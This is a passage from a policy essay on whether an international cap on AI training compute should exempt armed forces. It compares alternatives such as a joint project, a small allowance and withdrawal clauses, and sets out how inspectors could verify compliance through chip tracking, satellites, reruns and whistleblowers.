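Comparing the two weapons conventions suggests that a treaty with inspections and a precise allowance works better than one with a vaguely defined purpose and no inspections. But the treaties differ in both respects, so it is impossible to tell from this comparison which mattered more. Good inspectors might have exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme despite the treaty's vague wording, and the chemical treaty might have failed without inspectors, even with a precise allowance.

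Chemical weapons may also have been easier to give up. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre argue that arms control succeeds most often for weapons that are not especially valuable. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical ones, yet countries have kept them because they are useful. If defence ministries come to see the largest AI models as more like nuclear weapons than chemical ones, the success of the chemical convention will be a poor guide to how they would treat a training cap.

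Lamberth and Scharre also find that countries at war have generally obeyed complete bans better than rules with exceptions, because everyone can see when a complete ban is broken. This counts against exemptions, but a training cap would apply mainly in peacetime. Lamberth and Scharre note that the SALT, ABM and INF treaties, which also limited weapons in peacetime, worked for a time despite their complicated rules.

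Nobody can know what would have happened without the exemptions. Some countries might have refused to join the nuclear treaty if it had ruled out submarine reactors, and a treaty with a gap in its safeguards may be much better than no treaty. The United States won the exemption it wanted for military emissions and still never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, but another government might have ratified after getting the same concession.

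The cases are also few and not a random sample. Historians pay more attention to disasters such as Sverdlovsk than to exemptions that caused no trouble, which may make exemptions look more dangerous than they usually are. Secrecy has the opposite effect. Outsiders might never have learned of the Sverdlovsk accident if Compound 19 had released its spores over empty countryside, and no one can count the failures that armed forces have kept hidden.

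## What could replace a full exemption, and could it be verified?

A government that refuses to put its defence ministry under a training cap might still accept something narrower than a full exemption. Some proposals hold armed forces to the same cap as companies, and others give all training above it to one international project. A treaty could also let armies use AI freely but not train above the cap, allow each country a little extra training at an inspected site, or let a government leave after giving notice. All of these depend on inspectors learning enough about secret data centres to check compliance, and by late 2026 nobody had publicly shown that inspectors could do this against a determined state.

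### No exemption

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the best-known case against any exemption in a TIME essay in March 2023. He wanted governments to shut down the largest computing clusters, cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model, and lower the cap as algorithms improve, with "no exceptions for governments and militaries". The one exception he considered was for AI trained solely on problems in biology and biotechnology, without text from the internet.

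Yudkowsky expects a superhuman AI built with anything like current methods to kill everyone, so it makes no difference to him who builds it. He wants governments to track every AI chip sold and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. The main weakness of his proposal is that governments have little reason to agree to it unless they share his view of the danger.

Scher and colleagues have turned a similar idea into a draft treaty. Each party promises not to carry out training runs above 10^24 FLOP or let anyone in its jurisdiction do so. The article doesn't mention armies, but the cap binds them because they are part of the state. The treaty's technical body could approve larger runs for purposes such as safety tests, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Defence is not among the examples, but the body could also approve runs for other activities that its director-general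 considers safe. The United States and China could each veto an approval, so the Pentagon could not get permission to train a military model above the cap if Beijing objected.

Under the draft, armed forces could still use existing models, including those trained above the cap, and refine them with up to 10^23 FLOP of further training. They could also train small models, using up to 10^22 FLOP, without telling anyone. None of the articles regulates the use of AI in weapons.

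The rules for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would be much harder for a defence ministry to accept. Before such a run, the ministry would have to give the technical body's staff supervised access to all the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. An intelligence agency that wanted to train a model on intercepted messages would therefore have to show the messages to foreigners, who could remember what they saw even though they could not take any data away.

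*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the text from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, protected secrets better. The international agency it created would keep the details of a declared run to itself unless it found a violation. Under the later draft, the technical body passes everything it learns to the United States and China, which gives each country more assurance about the other but less privacy.

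Scher and colleagues make one concession to armed forces by suggesting that inspectors could rely more on automated checks, and have less physical access, at sites that matter to national security. The notes to the draft explain that armies and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centres, some of which do work unrelated to AI. This would exempt the sites from part of the inspections but not from the cap, because someone would still have to confirm that they were not doing forbidden training. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other countries might consider the different treatment unfair.

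If no method gave enough assurance about a site, its chips would have to stay switched off. A military could lose the use of a working data centre because inspectors were unsure about it, and would probably find that harder to accept than the cap itself.

### One international project above the cap

Miotti and Wasil proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, in *Taking Control* (2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that matches people at most mental work. A global cap would stop the race between companies, while MAGIC, a secure institution governed by its member states, would research advanced AI and maintain a "kill switch" for halting AI development in an emergency. Bilge's draft treaty has a similar joint laboratory, but with its own cap.

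A joint project could remove the main motive for a defence exemption. If the United States and China jointly governed the only project above the cap, neither would need its own programme to avoid falling behind.

A joint project would still be an exemption. It would train models considered too dangerous for anyone else to train, perhaps with the same unreliable methods. In the earlier example where all projects share a flaw, one exempt run carried nearly as much risk as two, so merging two military programmes into one would reduce the risk very little by itself.

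Supporters of a joint project can answer that, without rivals, it could work slowly and stop when something looked wrong. If that reduced the chance of disaster when alignment methods fail from 90% to 10%, the total risk from one run would fall from 18% to 2%. The argument for a joint project therefore depends almost entirely on whether it would be more careful than a national one.

The project's members would also have to decide who could use the results. Letting each government take a copy of the model home would give every member's army a model larger than the cap allows, but if nobody could take a copy, defence ministries would gain little from joining. The host country could also seize the project in a crisis, so its rivals would want a way to disable the computers before that happened.

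### Free military use below the cap

A treaty could let armies use AI as they liked, provided that they never trained a model above the cap. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report led by researchers at Oxford, concludes that detailed regulation of AI in mobile devices such as weapons would face severe political obstacles. Inspectors would have to examine the software inside a rival's drones, whereas they could enforce a training cap mostly by inspecting large data centres.

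Verification is difficult because an army might use the same data centre to run a model and to train one. The simplest way to protect its secrets would be to let it keep some unmonitored chips, but too few to break the cap. With the H100 chips and optimistic speeds assumed earlier, about 32 chips would take a year to reach 10^24 FLOP, so the lowest proposed caps would allow an army only a few dozen unmonitored chips. A cap of 10^27 FLOP would allow about 32,000, as long as the army did not link them to others or let a run continue for several years.

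Governments that wanted a low cap on AI training would have to accept inspections at almost every military data centre that runs AI. A high cap is therefore much easier to combine with military secrecy, although it also lets everyone train more dangerous models.

This option does little to stop governments from misusing AI, since an army could still use models below the cap for surveillance or cyberattacks.

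### A small allowance at one inspected site

Another compromise could follow the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets countries make small amounts of banned chemicals at declared sites. A training cap could similarly let each country exceed the cap by a limited amount at one military site. The easiest way to enforce that limit would be to restrict the number of chips there. A site with 320 H100s would take about a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, ten times the lowest proposed cap. Inspectors could count the chips without seeing the training data.

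The number of chips would have to fall as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year. To keep the site equally limited, the treaty would have to reduce its 320 chips to about 107 after one year and 36 after two. A defence ministry would resist this, especially if it suspected its rivals of secretly improving their own algorithms.

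The closest existing proposal is the "hardwired pause" that more than two dozen researchers called for in October 2026. Two of them explain in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that factories would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which can run existing models but lack operations needed for training. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of the group suggest keeping some training chips in internationally governed "scientific preserves".

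An army without access to a preserve would eventually be unable to exceed the cap, however the treaty was worded. But governments would have to phase out the chips they already own, and a defence ministry might hide some. The pause could last a decade or more, according to its designers, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

Even a small allowance for AI training above the cap might be unsafe, unlike the chemical allowance, because a dangerous ability could appear just above it. If each party were allowed one site, every additional party would also add a place where something could go wrong.

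### A right to leave the treaty

A withdrawal clause could replace an exemption. A government would accept the cap now but keep the right to leave if it later decided that the cap threatened its survival. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows withdrawal after 12 months' notice when "extraordinary events" endanger a country's "supreme interests". Finke proposed four months' notice in a 2026 analysis, and the ABM Treaty required six.

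Requiring a state to give notice before leaving a shared cap makes leaving less attractive, because its rival could then leave too. In the earlier game between two equal states, a state did better than under the cap only if it alone was exempt, and both lost if both left. A state that is ahead might still leave, because it could gain even if its rival left too.

The warning rivals get depends on when the departing state starts training. A run of 10^27 FLOP on 100,000 H100s would take about 116 days, roughly as long as a four-month notice period. If the state obeyed the cap until the notice ran out, its rivals would have almost eight months' warning before it finished the run. If it secretly started on the day it gave notice, it could finish at about the time the cap stopped applying to it. Inspections would therefore have to continue until the end of the notice period.

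Scher and colleagues propose much stricter conditions for withdrawal than earlier treaties did. A departing country would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment during the notice period. Other countries could still sabotage or attack its facilities if it later tried to build superintelligence. These conditions would protect the rest of the world, but they would make the withdrawal clause nearly useless to a government that wanted reassurance, so few defence ministries would give up an exemption in return for it.

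A determined government may still leave an agreement. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006. UN sanctions have not made it give up its weapons.

### How inspectors would check compliance

Inspectors would start by finding and counting the chips. This is practical at a few points in the supply chain where production is concentrated. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Under their draft, inspectors would follow each new AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Governments would have 120 days to find their existing clusters of more than 16 H100s or the equivalent, and would update a register of them every 90 days. China's growing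 chip industry makes this harder because it gives the government a supply that foreign companies do not control.

Governments would also search for data centres their rivals had not declared. Large ones use a lot of electricity and give off heat that satellites can detect. Scher and colleagues think that sites with more than 100,000 H100s are hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably find sites with about 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think that those with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. A low cap is therefore much harder to enforce by satellite than a high one.

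The draft would let inspectors visit suspicious sites. A country would have 24 hours to open a site and could face up to 20 of these challenge inspections a year. But both the United States and China would have to approve each one, so either could block an inspection of its own bases. The earlier draft treaty left the decision to a majority of a 15-member council. Neither government would easily accept a majority vote, but it would make inspections of the two countries that matter most much more likely.

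The number of inspections can decide whether a treaty succeeds. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 only the number of inspections separated the American and Soviet positions on a complete ban on nuclear tests. The United States wanted at least seven a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. That August they signed a treaty that banned tests in the air, in space and under water but left underground tests legal. This effectively exempted the tests they could not agree how to inspect.

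Inspectors at a declared data centre would have to work out what the chips were computing. Power use and the traffic between chips give some clues. With 2025 methods, training requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables could let a site run models but not train them. The operator could also declare every job, and inspectors could rerun some of them on computers they trusted to see whether the results matched.

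Inspectors could check a site by rerunning a small random sample of its work, leaving nearly all of it unseen. Suppose the site divides its work into many small pieces, and 1% of them secretly belong to an illegal training run. If inspectors pick 300 pieces at random, the chance that at least one comes from that run is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The method fails if the site has chips that inspectors don't know about, or if the operator can replace the records before the check.

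Finally, people inside a secret programme might report it. Scher and colleagues propose protecting whistleblowers from punishment and offering them and their families asylum. They think this could be one of the few ways to learn about work inside military bases. If 500 people worked on an illegal project and each had an independent 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be 92%. With 50 people, it would be 22%. Military discipline and the fear of prison could make either figure much lower.

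### Why an exempt site weakens these checks

An exempt site makes missing chips easy to explain. Suppose a country has bought a million AI chips and inspectors can find only 980,000. The country would normally have to account for the other 20,000, but if it has an exempt base that inspectors may not enter, it can say the chips are there. Inspectors could not tell whether that was true or the chips were in a hidden commercial data centre. At the speeds assumed earlier, 20,000 chips could perform about 6 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, 600 times a cap of 10^24.

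The other checks are less useful for similar reasons. A satellite image of a huge military data centre isn't evidence of a violation if the treaty allows the building. A worker there has no violation to report if every training run at the site is legal. Inspectors at the gate could count the chips that entered, which would at least show whether chips had disappeared elsewhere. They would then know roughly how large a model the site could train, but not what it was training.

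Inspectors can check a limit on size much more easily than a limit on purpose, so letting them inside would not solve the problem if the exemption depended on what the model was for. A model for analysing satellite images and one intended for sale to banks could need identical calculations, so a rerun would match the operator's records in both cases. Inspectors could see that the site had exceeded 10^24 FLOP, but they could not tell from the chips whether the reason was permitted.

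Even a full cap would leave the problem of entirely secret sites. Suppose that, before an illegal run is finished, chip records have a 60% chance of exposing it, satellites a 50% chance and whistleblowers a 40% chance. If these checks are independent, all three miss it 12% of the time. But a government that diverted chips at the factory and installed them in a bunker might defeat several checks at once. If the checks' failures overlapped as much as these percentages allow, all three would miss 40% of illegal runs.

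In the two-state game, a government facing a 2% risk from each programme would tolerate up to a one-in-three chance that its rival cheats in secret. Even if the rival was certain to try, the government would accept a 12% chance of success, but not a 40% chance.

### What engineers have built so far

Researchers have designed systems that would let inspectors check a data centre without learning its secrets, but there is no public record of two rival governments testing a complete one. *Verification for International AI Governance* describes a scheme in which data centres would install simple devices built only for verification, and rival governments would jointly check a separate data centre that analysed the results without revealing them. The governments would have to trust this shared data centre, but they would not have to open their own computers to each other.

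Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools of this kind could make AI rules credible without requiring states or companies to expose their secrets. His colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative are more cautious, noting that a method that is reasonable for road traffic data could be impractical for state secrets.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its research on verification warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that secure mechanisms inside chips would take two to five years to develop, and in late 2025 they knew of no significant progress. They think adding the mechanisms to existing chips could take another one or two years. Until then, inspectors would have to be on site or the chips would have to be turned off.

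*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* focuses on agreements that cover state projects, so its methods do not assume a cooperative company. Some of the simpler methods, such as visits, cameras and power measurements, already exist, and inspectors have used cameras and seals at nuclear plants for decades. But inspectors have no tested way to combine these methods at a military site whose owner is trying to deceive them.

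Progress on verification in 2026 was mostly in research. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* reports that development is under way and calls for many more teams to build designs aimed at specific claims. Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the AI security firm Gladstone AI, told Shapira in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that the technology to confirm a Chinese halt with confidence did not exist. The AI dialogue and incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September included no way to verify promises, as War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out.

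Martin and Kelly are more optimistic. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Just Security, November 2026), they argue that rules can constrain how developers build and release frontier AI in ways that others can verify, report and independently audit. This seems plausible for companies, since the signers of the White House accord have already agreed to outside auditors. A defence ministry might accept auditors with security clearances from its own country, but rival countries would have little reason to trust the auditors' reports.

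Amodo cites an encouraging precedent from nuclear arms control. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. To show that they could check this limit, scientists from each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site in the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment. Two rival militaries let each other's experts into some of their most secret places to enforce a numerical limit on weapons development. But the treaty did not enter into force until 1990, 16 years after it was agreed, which is a long time compared with the pace of AI.

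### How the options compare

The ratings in this table are rough judgements. They assume a treaty led by the United States and China.

| Option | Would major powers accept it? | Protection against loss of control | Protection against misuse | How well could inspectors check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full exemption | Most likely | Weak if projects share a flaw | Good against criminals, poor against governments | Badly |
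| Same cap and inspections for everyone | Least likely | Strongest | Strongest | Fairly well at large sites, badly at small secret ones |
| One joint project | Unlikely while rivals distrust each other | Depends on how careful the project is | Good if the model never leaves | Fairly well, because any other large run is illegal |
| Free military use, no training above the cap | Possible, especially with a high cap | Strong | Good against criminals, partial against governments | Fairly well with a high cap, badly with a low one |
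| Small allowance at one site | Possible | Weak if dangerous abilities appear suddenly | Good against criminals if nothing leaks, partial against governments | Well, if the limit is a number of chips |
| Same cap with a right to leave | More likely than without one | Strong until a major power leaves | Strong until a major power leaves | As well as the cap itself |

Even a badly inspected cap could carry a much lower risk of losing control of AI than an exemption would. In the earlier example with a shared flaw, the total risk of disaster is 19.8% if both governments have an exemption. If both instead tried to break a full cap and each had a 12% chance of succeeding, the risk would be about 4.1%. If each had a 40% chance, it would be about 11.8%. A government worried about losing control therefore has good reason to accept imperfect inspections of its own armed forces, as long as its rival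 accepts them too.

The choice is less clear for misuse by criminals and terrorists. Limits with a full military exemption already prevent much of that danger, so intrusive inspections of military sites would add less protection. Inspectors might also learn where a powerful model is and how to steal it. A small allowance could be a sensible compromise, though it would not restrain governments that misuse AI themselves.

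AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University in Sweden, finds that agreements among many countries tend to have weaker verification than agreements between two, even for equally dangerous weapons. It recommends prioritising how deeply inspectors can look and what triggers an agreement's provisions. The finding favours starting with the United States and China, as Scher and colleagues do, and adding other countries later, although the INF Treaty shows how a country outside a deal can strain it.

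Harris doubts that even those two will sign a treaty, because the US Senate would have to ratify it. He thinks a deal is more likely to come from direct talks between the two presidents after a deadly AI accident. Such a deal could start quickly, but negotiators would have little time to work out inspections, and each side might demand an exemption for any military site it did not want to open.

Several of the options would work better together. A treaty could ban military training above the cap, leave armies free to use smaller models, and let a government withdraw after long notice. This would address governments' fear of being trapped in a bad agreement without allowing secret training in the meantime. However the treaty is worded, defence ministries would still have to let someone check their largest data centres.
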